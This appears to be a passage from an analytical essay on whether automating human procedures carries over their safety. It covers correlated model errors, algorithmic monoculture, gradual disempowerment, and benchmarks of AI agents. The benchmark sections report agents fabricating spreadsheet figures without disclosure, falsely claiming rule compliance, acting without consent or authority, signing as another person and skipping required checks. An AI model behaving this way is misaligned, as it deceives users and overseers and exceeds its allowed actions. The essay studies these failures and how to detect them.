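Procedures can also include steps that are there for accountability and that nobody expects staff to follow. The senior pharmacists told Elgebli and colleagues that they usually couldn't check a patient's kidney or liver function because they had no access to the test results. One thought the procedures included this check "to cover the company". A designer who took the written procedure literally could automate a check that pharmacists seldom make and leave out the hesitation that protects patients.

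### When people already work like machines

One reply to the objection is that some services run by people are already "effectively automated". A supermarket cashier could do many things with a customer's shopping, but almost always scans it and takes the money. Cashiers have instructions and could be fired for ignoring them. In a larger organisation, one person's refusal may not change the outcome, because several people would have to refuse together. The more staff risk by departing from the script, and the more of them who must do so together to change the outcome, the less a service loses when machines replace them.

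This is a good reply when staff follow the script, but having a script doesn't show that they do. British pharmacies have been required to have written procedures since 2005, and their staff have a professional duty to follow them. The pharmacists in the simulation still skipped steps, even though no customers were waiting.

Observers also find it hard to tell from ordinary cases whether staff would depart from the script to prevent harm. A cashier may follow it all year and abandon it on the day a customer collapses. If staff depart from the script to prevent harm once in 10,000 transactions, someone who watches 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. If staff are too afraid of losing their jobs to stop a harmful transaction, the human-run process is less safe than it looks, and automating it won't make it safer.

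### When human variability causes harm

Hollnagel and Dekker regard human variability as indispensable, and cite evidence that breaking the rules can be safer in unusual situations. But this variability can also harm people. McMillan cites estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of people who receive healthcare suffer preventable harm from medication, and that a quarter of this harm is severe or life-threatening. In the pharmacy simulation, only three of the 12 pharmacists noticed that a child's prescription was for an adult inhaler device. A simple program that compared the device with the patient's age would catch this every time, if someone thought to write the rule and the data were correct.

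*Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (De Winter and Hancock, 2021) cites a 2004 figure that human error is the primary cause of 70 per cent of aviation accidents, while noting that flying has become much safer. The figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent, so it can't show whether automation would help. Suppose equipment faults would cause 100 accidents a year if nobody intervened, and that pilots prevent 97 of them but cause seven others. Human error would then account for seven of the ten accidents that happen, yet removing the pilots would raise the total to 100. The real numbers may be nothing like these.

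### The case for dividing tasks by ability

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list against its critics. They argue that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that designers automate a task when a machine does it better. The list is simple, applies to many kinds of work, and matches what designers have done in aviation, robotics and cars. Theories about teamwork between people and machines provide broad insight, but they are harder to test and don't give engineers an explicit answer about whether to automate a particular task.

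Their historical defence is stronger still. The 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill, and recommended giving people active roles. The report made much of Bainbridge's argument more than 30 years before she did, so its authors can hardly have believed that replacing a person would leave the rest of the job unchanged.

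This defence supports the report more than it supports using the list to judge safety. De Winter and Dodou treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which tasks designers automate, and say that, viewed this way, it isn't meant to guide engineering decisions. A theory can predict those decisions correctly even if some of them are unsafe. Fitts later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that the more detailed models of the types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

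Some of the list's statements are also out of date. It includes reasoning from examples to general rules as a human ability, but machine learning now does this too, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge. This weakens any version of the objection that depends on people having abilities that machines can never have. An AI system might notice the child's dose more reliably than a tired pharmacist. Its developers would still have to show that it does, and that it can hold back the medicine while it gets an answer from the doctor.

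### Where the objection is strongest

The objection that people add something beyond the written steps hardly applies to long multiplication, because the written steps are the whole method. It is stronger when staff handle rare and dangerous cases in ways nobody has recorded, as a pharmacist may do. A pharmacist can at least set aside a doubtful prescription and phone the doctor.

Flying and anaesthesia are harder because they can't stop while someone works out what is wrong. If an automatic system handles nearly everything, the person in charge may have to take over suddenly, with little recent practice. Bainbridge recommended that a process shut itself down automatically when that is simple and cheap. She thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she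 thought they shouldn't build the process.

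## What changes when the same process runs at much larger scale

Contrary to the fourth premise of the carry-over argument, running a process far more often can add serious harm even if the automated version handles each case exactly as well as people did. Copies of a machine can make the same mistakes everywhere at once, and their actions can affect one another. Some human processes are safe partly because they cost too much to use often. Even if each automated process is harmless, automating thousands of them could weaken people's influence over the institutions that serve them.

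### Two checkers and one mistake

Hospitals and banks often have a second person check the first person's work. If each checker misses 10 per cent of faults, and one checker's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both of them miss only 1 per cent. If the second checker is a copy of the first, both miss the same 10 per cent and the second check is worthless. Most pairs fall somewhere in between:

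probability that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that each checker misses a fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If p is 10 per cent and ρ is 0.5, the probability that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. It would be 1 per cent if the checkers were independent, so the correlation adds 4.5 percentage points.

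*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version of the formula for checkers with different error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana also point out that the faults both checkers miss can't outnumber those the better checker misses. If one misses 10 per cent of faults and the other 5 per cent, both miss 0.5 per cent if their errors are independent and 5 per cent if their errors overlap as much as possible. Someone who knows only each checker's accuracy could therefore misjudge the share of faults that both miss by a factor of ten.

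Scaling makes this worse because it tends to replace many checkers with one. A thousand benefit offices run by people have a thousand supervisors, who trained in different places and are tired on different days. After automation, one model may check the claims in every office, and it may also have decided them.

### An experiment with 27 programs

People make correlated errors too. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately, then running the versions side by side and using the majority's output. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

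Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

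Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The published counts also show roughly how much a second program helped. An average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13, so the second program caught most of the first one's failures. But if the failures had been independent, as the theory assumed, the two programs would have failed together on fewer than one test in a million.

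About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem may be harder than others, rather than blaming the specification.

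Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that some of these critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the particular problem they tested, and that the method might still work if engineers allowed for shared faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so ruling them out takes even more tests.

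N-version programming has become more attractive now that AI can write programs cheaply. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many AI-written versions of a program, all built from one specification. Whether that helps depends on how alike the models are.

### How alike language models are

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the match rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models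 from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder for other models to catch. Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Together they miss 3.7 per cent, so the second model catches almost two thirds of the faults the first one misses. If newer models each miss only 4 per cent but their misses have a correlation of 0.6, together they miss about 2.5 per cent. The process is safer, but the second model now catches less than 40 per cent of the first one's misses. Someone who assumed that the newer models' misses were independent would expect the pair to miss only 0.16 per cent.

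Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14 per cent of questions.

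Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A formula from survey research converts their average correlation, φ, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of nine models acting as judges, with an average correlation of 0.391, was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

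People seem to be less alike. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question. This comparison deserves some caution, because Kohli drew the panels at random from the pooled labels of 100 people instead of studying real panels. Kohli also used the majority opinion of those 100 people as the answer key, so if the models shared a defensible reading of a sentence that differed from the majority's, it would count as a shared error.

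In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. An estimate based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3 per cent. Such estimates can be wrong because two groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model fails. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some may be errors in the answer key, which would also make every model appear to fail. But the result is a reason to count joint failures directly rather than estimate them from pairs.

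Choosing a checker from a different company is a common remedy, but it helps less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 models to read their judgements of true and false claims. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9 per cent of false claims) as when they came from the same one (9.8 per cent). With another way of reading the networks, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent, and much of that variation depended on how accurate the models were. Replacing a checker with a less accurate one from another company may therefore bring no benefit.

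Operators can measure how correlated their checkers' errors are by planting known faults and counting how many get past every checker. With 1,000 planted faults and two checkers that each miss 100, about 10 joint misses would suggest independence and about 55 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. Operators should also test human checkers on the same faults for comparison, because the old process had shared mistakes too. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the test can't cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

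Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. It asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. The test can prove that shared errors exist but not that they don't. Two models that both accept only the false statement are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

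### One algorithm for many employers

Shared mistakes also concentrate harm on the same people. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, the total number of wrongful rejections is the same whether or not they make the same mistakes. But almost every good applicant will be accepted by at least one employer if the decisions are independent, whereas a tenth will be rejected by all ten if the decisions are identical. Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers an "algorithmic monoculture".

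*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have detected a mental health condition and marked him down for it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as attitude to risk and speed of thought, and a model for each position compared their play with that of people already in the job. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants between 2018 and 2022. Some models screened for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of those companies was certain to be rejected by any other that used the same model.

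On average, 41.8 per cent of applications got no recommendation from the models. The researchers count these as rejections because employers rarely looked at them again. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten. If each application had independently had a 41.8 per cent chance of rejection, about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten.

Part of the gap would exist without monoculture. Independent employers would also reject weak applicants often, and people who keep getting rejected are more likely to submit a tenth application. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This supports their explanation, though applications written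 for an experiment may vary less in quality than real ones.

They also calculated that if every applicant had applied for every position, each would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But to reduce the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Some theorists think monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Kim and colleagues describe an argument that employers will hire about as many people with or without it, and that applicants every employer wants can choose their favorite job. If this is right, the average outcome may improve while the same people are rejected repeatedly. Whether that counts as safe depends on how bad repeated rejection is, since being rejected for every job may lead to losing a home and not just the disappointment of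 a single rejection.

A test for this has to follow individuals from one organisation to another, because an average would hide it. It should count the people whom every organisation rejects and compare that number with the number expected if the decisions were independent. It should also look at each position separately. Across all applications to pymetrics, Black applicants were recommended 90 per cent as often as white applicants, above the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use. But in about 11 per cent of the positions that the researchers could check, the ratio was below that threshold. The effect would be small if applicants could easily get a second decision from a person or from a system that works differently.

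### When runs affect one another

Copies of a machine can make the same mistakes without interacting. Other problems appear only because one run changes the conditions for the next. A navigation app that sends 50 drivers down a quiet street saves them all time. If it sends 5,000, the street jams, even though the app gave each driver the same advice for the same reason.

Kovařík's *My Alignment "Plan"* uses social media as an example of "network effects and phase transitions". A phase transition is a sudden change, such as when a small further drop in temperature turns water into ice.

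Rumours show how this can happen. Suppose everyone who shares a rumour tells ten people, and 8 per cent of those who hear it share it too. Each sharer then produces 0.8 new sharers on average, so the rumour dies out after about five people have shared it. Now suppose a "share" button makes sharing a little easier and raises the figure to 12 per cent. Each sharer now produces 1.2 new ones on average. If the rumour catches on, there could be about 38 new sharers in the twentieth round and 9,000 in the fiftieth. A study of individual messages would find hardly any difference, because telling ten friends a rumour is no worse than before and people are only slightly more willing to do it.

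Banks depend on a similar threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the classic sociological example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and all withdraw their money. Each withdrawal is an ordinary transaction, which the bank has handled safely for years because customers normally come at different times for different reasons. If millions of people gave AI assistants control of their savings, and the assistants all reacted to the same news, the withdrawals could arrive within minutes. Correlated decisions and interaction would then make each other worse.

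People also adapt to an automated process. A claimant who learns which words make a clerk more generous has learned about only one clerk. If a single model decides every claim in the country, the same words work on every claim, and anyone can post them online. Automation then changes the mix of claims, even if the model judged the original mix perfectly.

Ordinary trials often can't detect such effects. In the experiment on X, for example, users with either feed still read posts by people who were used to the algorithm and wrote with it in mind. The experiment could show what happens when one person's feed changes, but not what X would be like if nobody had an algorithmic feed. To measure that kind of effect, researchers have to vary how much of a whole community uses the process. They could automate 5 per cent of cases in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. If the harm per case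 is the same at every level, the cases probably interact little, at least up to the largest scale tested.

Sometimes the design of the process is enough to rule out interaction between runs. Using a calculator in Leeds doesn't change what anyone types into one in Cardiff. If no run's output can become another run's input, and the runs don't compete for anything scarce, the total risk of a billion runs is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

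### When expense was the safeguard

The harm formula takes the number of runs as given, but price partly determines that number and also affects which cases people choose. Suppose it takes 12 officers to follow a suspect around the clock. A police force with 120 officers to spare can follow ten people, so its commanders will probably choose the ten against whom they have the strongest grounds. Nobody needs a rule against following the whole city, because the force doesn't have enough officers to do it. If software can follow anyone for a penny a day, following a million people costs £10,000 a day, and commanders no longer have to be selective. This is true even if the software is more accurate than the officers and just as discreet.

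The US Supreme Court has discussed this change in two cases about location tracking. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS device to a car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Constitution, the majority because the police had physically attached something to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, argued instead that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical ones. Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that GPS tracking is cheap and secret, so it avoids two ordinary checks on the police, limited resources and public hostility.

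In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained nearly 13,000 records of where a suspect's phone had been over 127 days. The Court ruled five to four that police generally needed a warrant to get such records. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that this kind of tracking is easy and cheap compared with older methods. He added that phone companies store these records for everyone, so police can retrace the movements of a person they had no reason to suspect at the time, which officers on foot can't do. The dissenting justices thought the records were like other business records, which police could already get without a warrant. They disagreed about who owns the records and what the Constitution protects, not about whether tracking has become cheaper.

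The ruling in *Carpenter* replaced the limit that expense had imposed with a warrant requirement. Police must give a reason for each warrant, and a judge must take time to consider it. Designers of automated processes could deliberately add a similar limit by capping the number of runs or requiring someone to justify each one. Officials may not notice that they need such a limit, because the expense that protected people was never written into any procedure. Officials removed a limit in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that many people didn't owe.

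The effort needed to take part also keeps out false signals. A council that receives 500 individually written objections to a new road can reasonably conclude that many residents feel strongly, because each letter took someone an evening to write. If AI can write 500 different letters in a minute, the council can infer very little from how many it receives. Councillors could read each letter as fairly as before and still reach a worse decision.

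Effort and expense are crude safeguards because they deter legitimate uses as well as abuse. A long form discourages dishonest claims for a heating payment, but it also discourages people who qualify and are too ill to fill it in. High legal fees deter justified lawsuits as well as frivolous ones. It helps to find out whom a barrier was keeping out before removing it.

A lower price should have little effect on a process when price has little influence on demand. A firm with 300 employees will issue 300 payslips a month, however cheap they become. Where demand can grow, officials can compare the number of cases and the success rate before and after the price falls. Suppose a police force used to follow ten people a year and found evidence against four of them. If it now follows 1,000 and finds evidence against 50, the success rate has fallen from 40 to 5 per cent, and the expense probably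 used to deter police from pursuing weak cases. If both the number of people followed and the success rate stay about the same, something other than expense was limiting how many people the police followed.

### Many automations at once

The last problem can arise even if every process passes all these tests. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future through a long series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. They examine the economy, culture and the state.

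The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People have some open control over these institutions through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because they are needed. Kovařík, who credits the point to Kulveit, gives the example of a company that pays its employees less than they can live on and loses out to companies that offer better conditions. Ideas can fail in a similar way, because a belief that jumping off cliffs is fun would kill many of the people who held it.

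AI that can do people's work weakens this link. A company with no employees has no workforce to keep healthy. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to educate its citizens than one that taxes their wages. Competition adds pressure to automate decisions, because an organisation that waits for people to decide may be slower than one that doesn't. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs its citizens may have little reason to stop them.

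Automating many processes could disempower people even if every decision along the way is reasonable. A regulator who approves automated heating payments can be right that they pose no threat to democracy, and right again about each of the next thousand processes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the result as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost their meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic way to get it back. By this definition, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered, while a country that automated most of its government but could reverse the decision would not qualify.

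One critic doubts that the process would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own the companies when wages disappeared. AI systems wouldn't own capital unless someone let them, and governments could tax them if they did. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas succeed, even if AI produced most of them. The critic can't see how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control, provided they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Power would become concentrated among a few people, and the critic thinks only misaligned AI would take it from them too.

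This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it gives most people little reassurance. The critic agrees that states could lose their reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need. Owning capital protects only those who have enough of it, and a right to tax protects people only while the government still answers to them. Someone also replied to Kovařík's post that the economy already serves people badly, giving the example of Walmart employees whose wages are so low that many rely on welfare. If the reply is right, being needed does not guarantee good treatment, though it could still be better than not being needed.

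Handing decisions to AI may not be bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might look after their interests better than they do. Some also hope that everyone could have a personal AI representative. Kulveit (2025) replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would have AI too, and would be better at coordinating. A tenant with an excellent AI adviser may still lose power to a landlord who owns 50,000 flats and has an equally good adviser. Kulveit concludes that personal representatives would help a little, but that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

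Jedlička objects that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out resistance. In the paper, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have noticed what a technology was doing to them and organised against it, and Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major conflict before it arrives. The critic's notes similarly suggest that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on when people act. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If workers wait until machines can do everything they do, they can still protest and vote, but striking will no longer stop production.

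Direct evidence is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes itself as the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It found conversations in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving people's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority. In conversations on which users had given feedback, the potential for disempowerment rose over time, but the researchers couldn't say why. The study shows that some people hand over personal decisions when it is easy to do so, but not that companies or governments have become less responsive to people, which is the argument's central claim.

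A trial of one automated process can't settle that claim, because any single process contributes too little to measure. The evidence would have to come from whole institutions over many years. Researchers could track how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, how often appeals overturn automated decisions, and whether elected officials have ever managed to switch a system off against the wishes of the organisation that runs it. A city could also run its benefits office by hand for one week each year, to check that staff still know how to decide benefit claims while there is time to train them if they don't. If the week went without much trouble, residents would have good reason to think they could take the process back.

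## Experiments on how AI agents carry out human procedures

An automated process has to do what the human-run one did for its safety to carry over. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do this. An agent is an AI model that can use tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet to carry out a task over many steps. So far, agents often reach the right result without following the prescribed procedure, and checking only the result doesn't reveal this.

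### People and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. One task, for example, was to copy the amounts from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any software they liked. Four agents also attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

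The researchers recorded each person's mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots, and they collected similar records from the agents. People took 981 actions on average and agents took 34, so comparing individual actions would have meant little. Instead, a program split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring segments with the same purpose into steps, gave each step a short label, and matched the person's steps with the agent's. The researchers corrected the matches by hand.

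At this level, agents worked much as people did. The paper's main figure is that people and agents shared 83 per cent of their steps, almost always in the same order. The appendix gives 75 per cent for all person-agent pairs, and 84 per cent for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI. Pairs of people also shared about 84 per cent of their steps.

Most of the resemblance between agents and people disappeared in the finer detail. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything (a program-use rate of 93.8 per cent), even visual work such as designing a logo. Within the matched steps, agents shared 34.9 per cent of the smaller steps with people who also used programs, but only 7.1 per cent with people who didn't. This difference can affect safety, because someone who builds a slide by hand sees every change as it happens and so checks some of the work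 without planning to. An agent that generates the slide from code has to check it separately.

Some agents made things up. One couldn't read the amounts in pictures of bills, so it invented plausible ones and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies instead.

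The labels used in the comparison often repeated what the user had asked for, so a step in which an agent invented five receipts could be labelled as a script that read them. A match therefore shows only that an agent appeared to take the same step as a person, and the true overlap may be lower than 83 per cent.

Agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3 per cent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The OpenHands costs don't include the time someone would need to check the agent's work.

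Reviewing and debugging AI's work may take considerable time. In a study by Wang and colleagues, freelancers who had AI do a whole task ended up doing this instead of their usual work, as critics of the substitution myth would expect. They took 17.7 per cent longer than people who worked without AI, while those who used it for single steps were 24.3 per cent faster. But the freelancers chose how to use AI, and the study's percentages imply that only about three of the 48 handed over whole tasks, so the slowdown could easily reflect who those people were rather than how they used AI.

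These agents were from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the 16 tasks with the much stronger agents of 2026. The closest study, *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), analysed existing recordings of people and agents using a fixed vocabulary of actions and methods. It also found that agents resembled people more in their methods than in their individual actions. But the agents less often tried to correct mistakes, ask for help or recover from problems. Some of this may be harmless, since an agent that makes fewer slips has less to correct. The drop in asking for help is more concerning, because asking is one of the main ways a pharmacist stops a dangerous prescription.

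### Agents under written rules

The freelancers' instructions described what to produce but not how. Many organisations also prescribe the steps. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in fictional companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, an agent had to schedule exit interviews at a university. The rules were in the handbook, some amendments were in the inbox, and the departing employees had said when they were free. A program then checked that the calendar contained the right interviews and exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus three new ones.

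Each task had about 13 requirements, and an agent passed only if it met all of them. The best of 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 per cent of the time, and most of the other leading configurations passed less than 25 per cent of the time. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Others obeyed a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it, or reported that they had followed a rule when they hadn't.

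The pass rate alone doesn't show that agents are worse than office staff. An employee with an independent 92 per cent chance of meeting each of 13 requirements would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the best agents' scores. Researchers would have to give the same tasks to people to find out whether replacing staff would make an office less safe. They would also have to weigh failures by seriousness. More than a quarter of the requirements are prohibitions, and emailing an insurer without approval is worse than using the wrong template.

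*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) scored AI agents separately on their results and on the procedure they followed. Its 47 simulated cases were built from the real work of patient advocates, who help people get the care their doctors recommend. To get a patient a walking frame, for example, an advocate has to find out which insurance plan pays, obtain a prescription and place an order. Each time the agent acted, a program checked whether the agent had the necessary permission and evidence, and whether the rules prohibited the action.

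The 14 models tested achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those runs. In 164 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent. In 126 it acted or sent a message without the required evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs had more than one of these faults. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes 81.6 per cent of the time, but achieved them while following all the rules only 52.5 per cent of the time. Someone who checked only whether patients got their walking frames would greatly overestimate how well it did the job.

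Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two models a route known to work. The share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for one model and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent for the other. This gives some support to the carry-over argument when people can write down the whole procedure, because agents seem to follow a complete list of steps well and to go wrong mainly when they have to work out the steps themselves. However, few written procedures are that complete, as the pharmacists' departures from theirs showed.

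Other tests had similar results. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks and found that none came very close to full compliance. Agents sometimes changed records before finishing the required checks. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents ordinary work requests, and some tried to sign documents under another person's name. The software stopped some of these attempts, but the agents still broke a rule.

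The exact rates may be unreliable. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of successful runs on a customer-service test, depending on the model and the type of customer. Their judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models they tested, and quirks of the simulated customers sometimes produced successes by accident. In the simulated office in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled one while trying to select a few customers received all of them. The researchers had to discard dozens of runs. A fault like this can make an agent look careless when the simulation caused the error, or hide a real failure.

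### Right answers without the checks

Skipping a step matters even when the answer is right. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four open-weight models on 13 written business procedures. On the procedure for verifying business customers, each model reached between 31 and 49 per cent of its correct answers without doing any of the prescribed checks.

To see why this is dangerous, suppose 95 per cent of a bank's business customers are honest. An agent that approves every firm with tidy paperwork, and never looks anything up, could be right about 95 per cent of the time. But it would also approve every fraudster with tidy paperwork, and the bank ran the checks to catch those few cases.

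Across 12 procedures, agents reached the correct answer without following the procedure in only 2.1 to 4.5 per cent of all runs, and these runs were concentrated in a few procedures. Schabert and Peters reduced this share to 0.2 to 0.3 per cent by having a server give the agent each step only after the agent reported finishing the previous one. This cost two to three times as much and lowered the overall accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, partly because they could no longer get the right answer by a shortcut. Accuracy fell most on some branching procedures, where an agent needs to look ahead.

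Giving agents one step at a time clearly prevents them from skipping a whole procedure, but it may not prevent them from skipping part of one. Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When they counted only runs that used every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with one step at a time than with the whole procedure. Giving one step at a time also makes it more important that the procedure is well written, because an agent that sees only one step can't notice that the next one contradicts it.

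Inspectors can catch skipped steps by reading the record of what an agent did. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 50 runs in which researchers took away an agent's tools for finding or cross-checking a value and then supplied the correct value as its answer. Scoring the answers could not flag any of these runs because every answer was correct, but a simple check of the record flagged all 50. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a checker that could search the record caught 97 per cent of planted faults and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of clean runs. Checkers that relied on the agent's own report did far worse. The researchers devised the faults in both experiments, so the catch rate for unexpected faults could be lower.

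Asking agents to check their own work helps less. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten coding agents checked their work in 99.5 per cent of runs, but many errors remained, and the agents fixed only about half of the ones they found.

A record is also of limited use for checking rules about an agent's manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent, running on the older GPT-4o, that helped people reflect on their work. It followed rules that anyone could check by counting, such as a two-sentence limit on replies. It was also told not to be overly agreeable, yet it expressed approval in 51.7 per cent of its turns. An inspector reading the record would still have to decide how much approval is too much.

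### Whether reviewers can still catch the mistakes

Many trusted processes depend on someone who reads finished work and judges whether it is good enough. In AI safety research, for example, researchers run experiments, colleagues review the results, and someone combines them into a judgement about whether a new model is safe to release. A leading proposal is to have agents do more and more of this research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that human review would then become less reliable, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

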